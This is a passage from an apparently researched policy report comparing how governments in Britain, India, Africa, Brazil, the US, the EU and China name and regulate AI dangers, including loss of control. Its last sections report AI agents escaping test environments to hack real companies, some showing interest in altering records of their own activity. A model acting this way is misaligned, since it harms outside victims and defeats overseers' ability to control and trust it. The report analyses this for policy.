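A stronger argument for patience is that Britain has little leverage. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and a company that feared a British veto might stop giving the institute the early access that makes it useful. A veto would also do little about models whose weights anyone can download from abroad. The EU is trying the alternative, and its AI Office has been able to demand access to models since August 2026. It's too early to tell how companies will respond.

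Putting access and expertise first made good sense in 2023, when the government had very little of either. The need to build them is a weaker reason to delay now that the institute has three years of experience. Some of the gaps would be easier to close than others. Ministers could require access and incident reports without deciding what level of risk is unacceptable, and a legal right to access might have made the negotiations of autumn 2026 unnecessary. A power to halt releases would be harder to create because it requires a definition of unacceptable risk, and the lack of one is the first gap on the committee's list.

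Even a veto over releases wouldn't cover the danger Burnham stressed most, that AI could start to build better AI with little human involvement. This would happen inside a company's own data centres, possibly months before there is a release to stop. The committee therefore wants controls on how companies train models and use them internally. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, but under current British law a company could refuse to let them in.

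## India, African states and Brazil: exclusion and dependence as the main risks

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to regulate. People in India, Brazil and Africa mainly use AI built by American and Chinese companies, and their governments worry most about missing its benefits and depending on foreign suppliers. They also worry about existing harms, such as deepfakes and biased software. Their main documents date from July 2024 to November 2025, and India is preparing a newer one.

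### Acting on AI that others build

An official with a small staff and budget does more good by working on problems they can act on than by writing about dangers that only foreign companies can prevent. A health minister in Zambia, for example, can't inspect a laboratory in California or delay its next model, but she can decide whether rural clinics get software that reads chest scans, check that it works on Zambian patients, and make sure the clinics can carry on if the supplier doubles its price.

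Going without AI can also do harm. In a district with no radiologist, scans may go unread unless imperfect software reads them. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) estimates that generative AI could add $110 billion to $220 billion a year to Africa's GDP. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that Africa gets 5 percent of a consultancy's figure for the worldwide gain, but even a much smaller gain would pay for many clinics.

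Some of the harms need no forecasting. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped to inflame ethnic tensions.

The weakness in this argument is that a danger is no smaller when a government can do little about it. If someone used a frontier model to create a dangerous pathogen, a resulting epidemic could reach Zambia whether or not Zambian officials had planned for it.

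### India's guidelines and the law it may now need

India's IT ministry appointed a drafting committee in July 2025 under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras. The committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025) were published that November. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is to prefer responsible innovation to caution when all else is equal.

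The Indian committee named six kinds of risk: malicious use, bias, poor transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. It treated dependence as a separate category, since by "systemic" it meant disruption to the supply of AI, for example from geopolitical instability or a market dominated by a few companies. The EU uses the term for the dangers of very capable models.

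Other dangers are specific to India. Software that analyses medical images could reveal the sex of a foetus and help parents illegally select for boys, so the committee wanted officials to review the law on prenatal testing. It also singled out deepfakes of women and recommendation systems that exploit children.

To guard against loss of control, the committee wanted people to be able to overrule AI at critical points, especially in important infrastructure. For systems that act too fast for this, such as those used in automated share trading, it suggested circuit breakers that stop them automatically.

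The remedies were mostly light. Regulators would apply existing laws and avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they were necessary. Companies would adopt voluntary safeguards in return for benefits such as official certification. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report problems without fear of penalties. India's AI Safety Institute would test systems and advise regulators.

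For the Indian government, sovereignty mainly means having its own computing power and models. By August 2025 it was offering more than 38,000 AI chips to researchers and companies at subsidised prices, and building a secure cluster of 3,000 more for "sovereign and strategic applications". It was also covering up to a quarter of the computing costs of four start-ups developing Indian models, partly in exchange for shares. This creates a conflict of interest like Canada's, and possibly a worse one, because the same government programme funds the start-ups and runs the institute that would test their models.

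The committee saw no need for a separate AI law "at this stage", but officials began to reconsider within months. In April 2026 a new government group was preparing to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, as Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*. S. Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant, had written the foreword to the guidelines. Eight months later, in July, he said the existing rules had dealt with the early problems but "we may need to make a new law", according to Kumar (2026) in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.

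On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, covering AI safety, deepfakes and psychological risks. He said technology companies must bear much of the responsibility for preventing harm, according to the Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month*. By 6 December the paper was late, which the ministry attributed to developments in advanced AI models, according to the Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The guidelines still stand, but they no longer reliably indicate the government's views on legislation.

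### The African Union's continental strategy

African Union ministers adopted the bloc's AI strategy in Accra in July 2024. The OECD's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a database entry updated in May 2026, still lists it as current, with implementation running from 2025 to 2030. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the strategy is not binding, and each member state has to turn it into national policy.

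The African Union sorts the dangers into four groups:

- **Environment:** data centres use a lot of energy, and also water in places that are short of it.
- **Systems:** AI can be biased or leak personal data.
- **Social structure:** people lose jobs, inequality between men and women grows, and those without access to AI fall further behind.
- **African values:** foreign technology can distort elections, weaken national sovereignty and misrepresent indigenous knowledge.

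The strategy thus lists being left out of AI as a risk alongside being harmed by it. It also covers cyberattacks, disinformation and military AI in a section on safety and security. It warns that an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict, prompting each side to raise its defences in response to the other. It mentions existential risks only when recommending that the African Union's Commission lead Africa's part in global debates about them.

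The remedies include both regulation and a large effort to build local AI capacity. African countries would collect their own data, train their own specialists and develop AI that works in African languages. The African Union would also hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security and set up an expert group on AI's effects on peace.

Sovereignty here depends largely on who pays. The strategy says African governments and companies should provide most of the investment, to ensure "sovereign AI capabilities", but it also asks foreign development partners to support data sets, computing and skills. African companies invest little in AI, so this is understandable, but a country that relies on a donor for its computing power is still dependent. Progress may also be slow, because the core projects are not due to start until 2028.

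### Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil

Kenya's March 2025 strategy is more direct about the risks from foreign companies. It warns of "data colonialism", in which outsiders collect people's data and keep most of the profit, as well as job losses and the power of large platforms. It proposes building up Kenyan data, infrastructure and research, so sovereignty mainly means that Kenyans decide what happens to their data.

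Nigeria first published its strategy as a draft in August 2024. The government links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, but the strategy also has a formal framework for assessing and categorising risks. Sovereignty is partly about language. In April 2024 ministers announced a language model trained on five low-resource languages and on accented English, which foreign models often handle badly.

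Brazil's July 2024 plan, "AI for the Good of All", runs to 2028 and has a budget of about R$23 billion. The main danger it describes is reliance on foreign technology that doesn't suit Brazilians. The government wants one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and models trained in Portuguese on Brazilian data. About R$14 billion of the budget is for innovation in business, and only about R$100 million is for regulation and governance.

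The plan understates Brazil's concern about harm. The Senate passed a separate AI bill in December 2024 that sorts systems by risk, much as the EU does. The bill was still a proposal in November 2025, when the Indian committee listed it in a survey of other countries' rules.

### Whether sovereignty makes people safer

By July 2026 the Indian government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores because people had used them to disable electric vehicles remotely. Kumar reports that videos had shown battery-powered rickshaws that wouldn't move. The apps don't seem to have involved AI, but they show how foreign technology can physically stop rickshaw drivers from working. India also depended on two American companies for the remedy.

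Governments have a good safety reason to want to test AI locally. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* point out that developers can't check whether a system treats Indians fairly without data that represent them. Developers also need computing power to try out safeguards on a large scale. Research cited in Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* found that safety tests designed elsewhere don't work reliably in African settings. For example, a chatbot might refuse a request in English for instructions on making a poison but answer the same request in Hausa, and a test team in London could easily miss that.

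It is also reasonable to want a second supplier, because a hospital that can switch to another model is safer than one that stops working when a foreign company withdraws its service.

The argument for owning the models is much weaker. An Indian company's tumour detector can miss tumours as an American one can, and a local company may have less money to spend on testing. A government with its own models and data also has more power over its citizens. The African Union lists unlawful surveillance among the dangers of AI, but building sovereign systems does nothing to prevent it. Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business. Without such a rule, sovereignty could simply move the power to do harm from a foreign company to the government.

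### How much African governments write about safety

Iluobe and Selvan wanted to know whether African governments pay as much attention to AI's risks as to its opportunities. They read the full text of 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, by ten governments and the African Union. They also read the full strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, as they stood in mid-2026.

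The strategies were coded on four dimensions: tone (enthusiastic, cautious, or "instrumental", which treats AI as a tool that needs managing), emphasis on development, prominence of safety, and depth of institutional detail.

Emphasis on development was high in all 13 countries' strategies. Emphasis on safety was low in six (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia) and high only in Morocco and Nigeria.

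Iluobe and Selvan also distinguished "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power, weakened democracy and systems that pursue the wrong goals. Where governments wrote about safety at all, they nearly always meant proximate risks. They wrote little about the concentration of power or frontier systems. The researchers' plausible explanation is that a deepfake has an identifiable victim, often a politician, and officials can deal with it under laws they already know.

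For nine countries and the African Union, they scored safety in both the strategies and the speeches:

| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its speeches and statements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
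| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

Ethiopia has the largest gap. Officials may write carefully about risk in a long strategy while ministers giving speeches prefer to talk about growth, or the scores may be unreliable. It's hard to tell which, because Iluobe and Selvan report no check of whether two people would give the same document the same score. The 35 items are also spread over 11 speakers, about three each, so a single speech to investors could change a country's result.

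Two of the four dimensions barely distinguish the strategies, since all of them score high on development and all but Mauritania's count as "substantive" in depth. The paper also reports the number of countries inconsistently, as 12 in the introduction and 13 in the method section.

A bigger problem is how to categorise dependence. Iluobe and Selvan count technological dependency as a structural risk and say it gets little attention. But they also report that the Kenyan strategy names data colonialism and platform power, both forms of dependence. When officials write that they need their own data centres so that no foreign company can cut them off, a coder could record this as either development or safety. If coders usually choose development, these governments will seem less worried about risk than they are.

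The finding that they write little about frontier systems doesn't have this problem and is probably the most reliable result. The researchers read every document in full, and a near-total absence is easier to judge than the difference between "medium" and "medium-high".

### What a computer found in Indian documents

In *Artificial Intelligence Governance as Policy Discourse*, Sumit, Buragohain and Singh (2026) looked for similar patterns in India. They collected 260 documents from government websites, narrowed them to about 40 and chose seven, which they divided into 37 sections. The seven are the 2018 national strategy, two papers on responsible AI, a report on cybersecurity and ethics, and three papers from 2025 on growth, jobs and inclusion. The November 2025 guidelines aren't among them.

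They sorted the sections into topics with BERTopic, the program that Golpayegani and colleagues ran on EU texts. They then used word lists to score how far each section presented AI as a risk or an opportunity, and how positive its language was.

Innovation, growth and coordination between institutions were the main themes of the documents. Risk and security appeared in fewer sections, mostly those about regulation, while forewords and strategic passages were more optimistic. Sumit and colleagues also counted mentions of different groups of people. Informal workers, who have no formal contract or job security, came up most often. The documents mainly described how AI could make these workers more productive, and seldom how to protect them from it.

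The general picture fits the guidelines, but the method doesn't support much precision. The researchers set the program to form topics of at least ten sections each, so 37 sections could produce at most three topics. Yet the paper reports six themes, merged from a larger number. Either the program worked on smaller pieces of text than the paper describes, or the themes come mostly from the researchers' own reading. Iluobe and Selvan decided against this kind of analysis because their collection of speeches was too small and too varied.

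The choice of documents also affects the results. Six of the seven come from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, or from its technology hub, and only one from the IT ministry, which is responsible for regulating AI. One of the seven is largely about informal workers, which helps explain why these workers came up so often.

### Whether safety is a luxury

Iluobe and Selvan reject the argument that AI safety is a luxury good, and that a government that can't yet provide clean water or enough teachers should pay for those first and worry about safety once the country is richer. They think the argument has some merit as an explanation of what African governments do, but not as a justification.

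They reply that the most important risks are already present, as Kenya's elections showed. They also doubt that governments have to choose between safety and growth. Large technology companies influence which problems officials treat as urgent, and benefit when officials put adoption first. Other risks cross borders, and a few rich countries are writing the rules now. African governments that wait may end up with infrastructure and standards that are very hard to change.

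The argument that AI safety is a luxury is right about some kinds of work. Few poor countries could justify hiring a team the size of Britain's AI Security Institute to examine foreign models. Other precautions are cheap enough to be worthwhile even in a poor country. A health ministry can tell hospitals to keep a way of working without AI software, and an electoral commission can set up a telephone line for reporting fake recordings.

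The reply about present harms is persuasive, but it supports work on deepfakes and bias more than attention to frontier systems. If anything, it is a reason for a small ministry to leave frontier systems to others.

The reply about borders is the better argument for caring about frontier systems, and India's experience supports it. Its government put growth first and saw no need for an AI law, but began to reconsider within months as the technology and its threats changed. Still, Zambia can't make an American model safer by mentioning it in a national strategy, so the omission that Iluobe and Selvan found is less damning than it first looks. It matters more that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

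Governments can also share the cost. The African Union proposes a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, which could give its members expertise that few could afford alone. Its planned subjects are digital threats, political systems and critical infrastructure, so frontier models would still have to be added.

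## Which dangers the documents name, and whether loss of control is among them

African governments seldom write about humans losing control of advanced AI, and it isn't obvious that they should. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether this risk is a matter for governments or a distraction from harms that are already visible.

The case for addressing loss of control in national policy is that the first failure may be irreversible. If an AI system copied itself beyond its developer's reach and resisted shutdown, much of the damage would fall on people who had never used it, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. A government would need its tests, legal powers and emergency plans ready beforehand.

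People who call loss of control a distraction argue that governments have limited time and money. Fraud, biased software and job losses already harm people, and a ministry that assigns its few experts to a hypothetical disaster can't also assign them to these problems. They add that the companies responsible for present harms benefit when attention moves to future ones.

The two kinds of danger have become harder to tell apart. In 2026 OpenAI's models hacked outside systems, and another model attacked a real software project during a British government test. These episodes were visible, though they fell well short of AI that nobody can stop.

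Expert surveys don't settle which dangers governments should focus on. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes one in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 categories of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on current trends. Most of those 18 must be dangers other than loss of control, so someone who wants governments to concentrate on disinformation or cyberattacks could cite the same survey.

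Company documents give the distraction argument some support. According to *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an online essay that scores laws and company frameworks against a list of risks, the company frameworks are strong on technical safety, partly because safe products let the companies keep growing. In the essay's account, the frameworks ignore market concentration and worker displacement, problems the companies contribute to, and readers think the frameworks cover more than they do.

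If governments had the same habit, they would write at length about loss of control of AI and say little about fraud, bias and jobs. Researchers have looked for such patterns by counting keywords and by using a language model to classify documents.

### Ten keywords and a missing abbreviation

Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, a working paper from May of that year, examined official texts from Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Africa, Britain, the United States and the EU. They also included international bodies such as UNESCO. In each text they counted ten keywords as a share of all the words: risk, trustworthiness, privacy, reliability, intellectual property, safe, secure, liability, explainable and ethic. (Russia is missing from the table of results.)

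"Risk" made up 0.742 percent of the words in the British text and 0.046 percent in the Chinese one. If word frequency is a measure of concern, the British government was about sixteen times as concerned about risk as the Chinese government.

The researchers also report that no country's official documents addressed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. They suggest that lawmakers either thought existing laws were adequate or expected to need special laws only once someone had built AGI.

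The finding may only reflect word choice. In their conclusion, Koundouri and colleagues describe it as the absence of the term "AGI", and a government can worry about uncontrollable AI without using that term. China's standards committee, TC260, had already listed loss of control as a danger in September 2024, but its framework wasn't among the Chinese texts in the study. The finding was therefore already open to doubt when it was published.

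Later documents have overtaken it in substance:

- The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 requires companies with the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of them.
- TC260 opened an appendix on extreme risks with loss of control in September 2025.
- India's drafting committee listed loss of control among six kinds of risk in November 2025.
- Xi Jinping called for measures against it in July 2026.
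- The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, raised it in his statement to Parliament in October 2026.

All of these are about loss of control rather than AGI itself, so repeating the search for "AGI" might still miss them.

### How one word can double a country's score

The Chinese figures show how fragile this method is. Across the ten keywords, China has only three values other than zero: 0.046, 0.093 and 0.139 percent. These are what one, two and three uses of a word come to in a text of about 2,155 words:

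- 1 ÷ 2,155 = 0.046 percent
- 2 ÷ 2,155 = 0.093 percent
- 3 ÷ 2,155 = 0.139 percent

The Chinese text almost certainly contained the word "risk" only once. A second use, perhaps in a heading, would have doubled China's score.

The British text was much longer. Its lowest score above zero is 0.002 percent, and a single use of a word can round to that figure only in a text of at least 40,000 words. At one word in every 135, "risk" must then have appeared about 300 times or more. But Koundouri and colleagues list only two British documents, the AI Opportunities Action Plan and a House of Lords bill, which together seem too short. The plan is also mostly about growth, so it would be odd for it to use "risk" that often. Perhaps they counted a different British text.

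A few uses of a word can also make a short document seem very concerned about safety. The highest score for "safe" in the table, 0.761 percent, belongs to a declaration that members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, adopted in New Delhi in 2024. That works out to six uses in about 790 words. The EU's AI Act scores only 0.198 percent, but it is so long that this must mean well over a hundred uses.

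A word count also can't show what a writer meant. A minister who warns of "the risk of falling behind" adds as much to the score as one who warns of the risk of a pathogen. Australia's texts, which set out voluntary guardrails and proposals for mandatory ones, score 0.885 percent for "risk", the same as the AI Act, under which violations can lead to large fines.

Translation also complicates keyword counts, since the Chinese word *anquan* can become either "safety" or "security" in English. The Chinese text scores 0.139 percent for "safe" and zero for "secure". But "security" doesn't contain the exact string "secure", so a search for that string would miss every instance where a translator chose "security". This may partly explain why Koundouri and colleagues found little national interest in the keyword. English terms also change. Trump has made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's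 preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, so old search terms will miss some new American documents and misclassify others.

The most serious problem with the comparison is probably that it mixes different kinds of documents. The main Chinese text is a set of binding rules for chatbots, while the Norwegian one is a national strategy from 2020. The American texts are two memoranda from April 2025 on how federal agencies should use and buy AI. India's list includes the Information Technology Act of 2000, which is too old to be expected to discuss AGI. A difference between two countries in the table may therefore only reflect that one document is a regulation and the other a strategy.

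This means the keyword scores are close to useless for deciding whether the British and Chinese governments were equally concerned about risk.

### A language model reads a thousand documents

Reading whole passages avoids some of these mistakes but takes a long time, so *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do it. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and from CSET at Georgetown University, which runs AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and other documents on AI. Their October 2025 pilot study covered more than 950 of the archive's documents.

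To choose a model, the team had five models and six human reviewers classify the same six documents, according to CSET. The team compared cost and how well the raters agreed, and picked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The model then rated how fully each document covered 24 kinds of risk. The current scale has three levels. "No coverage" means the document doesn't mention the risk, "minimal" means a brief mention without specific measures, and "good" means measures in some detail, usually at least a paragraph. The document has to address the danger itself, so mentioning a regulator isn't enough.

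A test on six documents is weak evidence that a model can handle a thousand reliably, especially on rare subjects. In a later study of American federal documents, about one in 18 mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. If the team had drawn its six test documents at random from a similar collection, there would have been about a 70 percent chance that none of them mentioned it. The researchers may well have chosen them more carefully, but a model could still do well on this test without showing that it can recognise a passage about such AI.

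The update of 9 April 2026, announced in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extended the map to more than 1,000 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the project, lists the extremes:

| Risks that the most documents cover | Risks that the fewest documents cover |
| --- | --- |
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | The welfare and rights of AI systems |
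| Governance failure | Harm from AI systems interacting with each other |
| AI that isn't capable or robust enough | The devaluing of human work and creativity |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Neither column lists runaway AI. The most covered risks tend to be ones lawmakers already had categories for, such as privacy, so the ranking may reflect which problems are easy to legislate as much as which ones worry people.

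The map is much less useful for comparing governments. Most of the documents are American, federal and in English, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against treating them as representative of the world. A government is usually missing from the map only because the archive holds few of its documents.

Many of the documents also have no legal force. Of the documents classed as binding law in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 43 percent were defunct and another 12 percent were only proposals, according to the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven's summary of the April update. A failed bill is evidence of what some legislators feared, but not of what the government does.

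The model makes at least one systematic mistake. It tends to mark a document as covering a risk when the text merely contains the language of governance. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the researchers said they could not use the high ranking of "governance failure" because the model interpreted the category too poorly. The category still ranked second in the updated list. The team has revised its instructions to the model but was still working on a systematic validation, so relying on that ranking would be unwise.

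### How often American documents mention runaway AI

The American bias matters less to someone who wants to know about the United States. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, took the map's ratings for 684 federal documents, both enacted and proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. These are some of their counts:

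| Danger | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 |
| AI that isn't capable or robust enough | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
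| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's goals or values | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Greater inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Harm from AI systems interacting with each other | 9 | 1 |

The risk of AI pursuing its own goals appears in under 6 percent of the 684 documents, and only ten set out measures against it in any detail. Dangerous AI capabilities, such as hacking or designing weapons, appear in 18 percent.

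More than four times as many federal documents mention fraud as mention runaway AI, and more than twice as many mention discrimination. This is decent evidence against the claim that runaway AI has crowded visible harms out of federal policy. Inequality and worse work appear about as rarely as runaway AI, in 36 documents compared with 38, but a topic found in so few documents can hardly be the reason that jobs are mentioned so rarely.

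Each category only partly matches loss of control. "AI pursuing its own goals" includes a model that games its tests, which its operator may be able to correct quickly. "Dangerous capabilities" includes a model's ability to spread copies of itself, which could well lead to a loss of control. Adding the two figures would probably count some documents twice.

The paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of two misuse categories. The description printed under fraud is about weapons, and the one under cyberattacks and weapons is about fraud. This is probably only an error in the table, but if the language model used the same swapped descriptions, the counts for those two categories would need to be swapped.

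Hung and colleagues note that their method gives a narrow document the same weight as a major executive action. For example, a section of a flood-monitoring act that names machine learning as a possible research topic counts as much as a president's order on frontier models. Their collection also predates the 2026 measures, including the June memorandum in which Trump told security agencies to buy AI systems that people can monitor and correct. Adding that memorandum would barely change the count, although it may matter more than most of the 38 documents.

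### The dangers in the main documents

For a question this specific, it is more reliable to read the main documents and find the passage in which officials name each danger.

America's AI Action Plan warns that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the ..." (quoted in Bullock, 2025, *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*). The passage includes cyberattacks among these risks, so the plan clearly covers misuse. The plan also calls for research on "AI control systems" (AGORA copy), but out of concern about unreliable behaviour, and it does not warn that people could lose control of a system. A coder who counted the word "control" would probably have marked the plan, misleadingly, as concerned about loss of control.

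The same plan says more about jobs than the administration's rhetoric might suggest. It proposes funding rapid retraining for people who lose work to AI and creating a research hub in the Labor Department to study a range of scenarios for the labour market. Its discussion of rights concentrates on free speech, though it also calls for privacy and civil liberties protections when the government builds scientific datasets. Dependence comes up, unusually, in a passage praising open models because start-ups can use them without relying on a closed model's developer.

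Documents written by officials or their appointed drafters in China, the EU, Britain and India explicitly name loss of control as a danger, but the strategies of Canada and the African Union do not.

The four governments that name loss of control (the EU, Britain, Canada and India) also address visible harms. India's committee discusses deepfakes of women a few pages from its advice on circuit breakers, and the EU protects job applicants in the same law that covers frontier models. Job losses may get less attention, since the passages cited below for these four don't warn about them, whereas American, Chinese and African Union officials all raise the subject.

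These marks show only that a document names a danger. EU law requires companies with sufficiently advanced models to assess the risk of loss of control, while for Chinese companies that risk appears in a voluntary framework. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* suggests a very wide gap between naming dangers and enforcing rules about them. Only 2 percent of its scores are for provisions backed by enforcement, and nearly all of those are for EU laws.

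Each entry in the table gives the passage or provision behind the mark. A dash means there is no such passage to cite, but it doesn't prove that the document never mentions the danger.

| Document | Accident | Misuse | Loss of control | Rights | Jobs | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States: America's AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Unpredictable models where "lives are at stake" | Cyberattacks and weapons | Not named as a danger; research on control | Free speech; privacy in scientific data | Retraining for displaced workers | Start-ups tied to closed models; backdoors in foreign systems |
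| China: AI Safety Governance Framework (September 2024; version 2.0, September 2025) | Opaque models | Terrorists gaining knowledge of weapons | Opens the appendix on extreme risks | Privacy leaks | Lost jobs | Foreign restrictions on chips and software |
| EU: AI Act (amended July 2026) and Code of Practice (July 2025) | Products that harm health or safety | Cyber offence; sexual images without consent | Companies must assess it for the most advanced models | "Fundamental rights" | — | Only in separate strategy papers |
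| Britain: AI Opportunities Action Plan (January 2025); ministerial statement and speech (October 2026) | Agents that "behave unexpectedly" | Intimate images without consent | Possible extension of cyber rules to cover it | — | — | AI that others build and control |
| Canada: AI for All (June 2026) | — | Cyber and national security threats | Not named | Privacy | — | Foreign governments withdrawing computing |
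| India: AI Governance Guidelines (November 2025) | A database of AI incidents | "Malicious use", including deepfakes of women | Listed as a risk; people able to overrule AI | Bias; software revealing a foetus's sex | — | Supply disrupted by geopolitics or a few dominant firms |
| African Union: Continental AI Strategy (July 2024) | A false prediction of conflict | Cyberattacks and disinformation | Existential risks, as a subject for global debate | Bias, data leaks and unlawful surveillance | Lost jobs | Foreign technology weakening sovereignty |

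## What each government would count as safe

Naming a danger doesn't tell a developer when it has done enough about it. For that, officials need a standard, meaning something that must be true of an AI system before they will call it safe or under control. No government puts its standard in one sentence, but the main documents suggest a different central condition in each case:

- In the United States, officials have tested the system and found no serious threat to national security.
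- In the EU, the company behind the system has met its legal requirements.
- In China, people keep the system under control and the state can steer what it produces.
- In Britain, independent experts have tested the system and found no dangerous ability that its safeguards fail to contain.
- In India, Brazil and much of Africa, the system works fairly for the local population, and a foreign supplier can't suddenly take it away.

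These are simplifications, and most governments use more than one condition. EU law, for example, also makes some companies test for dangerous abilities. But officials tend to return to the main one. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Chris Fall, the director of the American testing centre CAISI, spoke of understanding frontier AI "and its national security implications" when he explained why measurement matters.

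### When AI agents left their tests

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got onto the open internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into real companies' systems. The developers disclosed the first of these incidents in July.

It isn't obvious what kind of failure this was. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it open to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out. Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures, because its models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement after a longer investigation, in which its researchers reran parts of the worst incident with stronger hints that the target was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased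 reasoning in its models as well as the faulty setup.

That makes the incidents less like accidents and more like loss of control, though whether they count as loss of control depends on the definition. The companies failed to direct their agents but could apparently still shut them down, so in Chin and colleagues' terms they lost control at a lower level and kept it at a higher one. The incidents therefore meet the broad definition in the EU's Code of Practice, but not the narrower one in the International AI Safety Report.

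OpenAI's case was probably more worrying than Anthropic's cases. The evaluation group METR found that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of their own activity, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its cases.

### What officials said about the incidents

The first American response was a brief statement by a White House official that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, knew about the OpenAI incident and was monitoring it, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Within days, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress proposed a bill to have the Commerce Department accredit outside auditors, according to Ted Lieu's office. The administration responded more fully in September with the White House accord, which Basu describes as making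 industry self-regulation Washington's response to the failures.

European Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before disclosing them publicly. The officials said the incidents showed why developers must monitor their systems, but left open whether the Commission would follow up formally, Foo (2026) reports. In Britain, ministers would not rule out legally requiring tests before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

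China's Ministry of State Security used the strongest language. In a translation published by Sinocism, it said that an OpenAI model "went rogue and escaped" and warned readers that their own phones and computers could be next. It added that the investigators had to use a Chinese open model because the leading American ones could not handle the malicious code. That part is broadly true, since the American models' safeguards hindered Hugging Face, the company under attack, when it investigated. The state news agency Xinhua went further and said the Chinese model had "saved the day", but ChinaTalk concludes that it mostly helped to analyse the attack afterwards.

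Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control" four days before OpenAI's disclosure, so he was not reacting to it. Chinese officials also risked little by criticising American companies. Their response to a similar failure at a Chinese laboratory would be much better evidence of the standard they apply.

### What their documents imply

Under the American standard, the incidents mainly show what the models can do. A model that breaks into real companies would very likely cross the hacking threshold in Trump's June order and qualify for the voluntary government review. But the threshold measures ability, so a model that hacks companies without being told to gets the same treatment as one that hacks only on request.

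The review may also come too late. In August, officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The incidents happened in tests that developers run before that stage. The order also tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Latham & Watkins, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*), but nobody seems to have intended these break-ins. Trump's June memorandum comes closest to addressing them. It requires security agencies to buy AI that people can monitor and correct, but does little about a laboratory's own experiments.

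Under EU law, whether a developer is in breach after a break-in depends on whether it assessed the risk, took adequate precautions and reported the incident. Developers of the most advanced models can't easily argue that such behaviour is outside their duties, because the European Commission says those duties cover a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. These developers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the Code, the report must include a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

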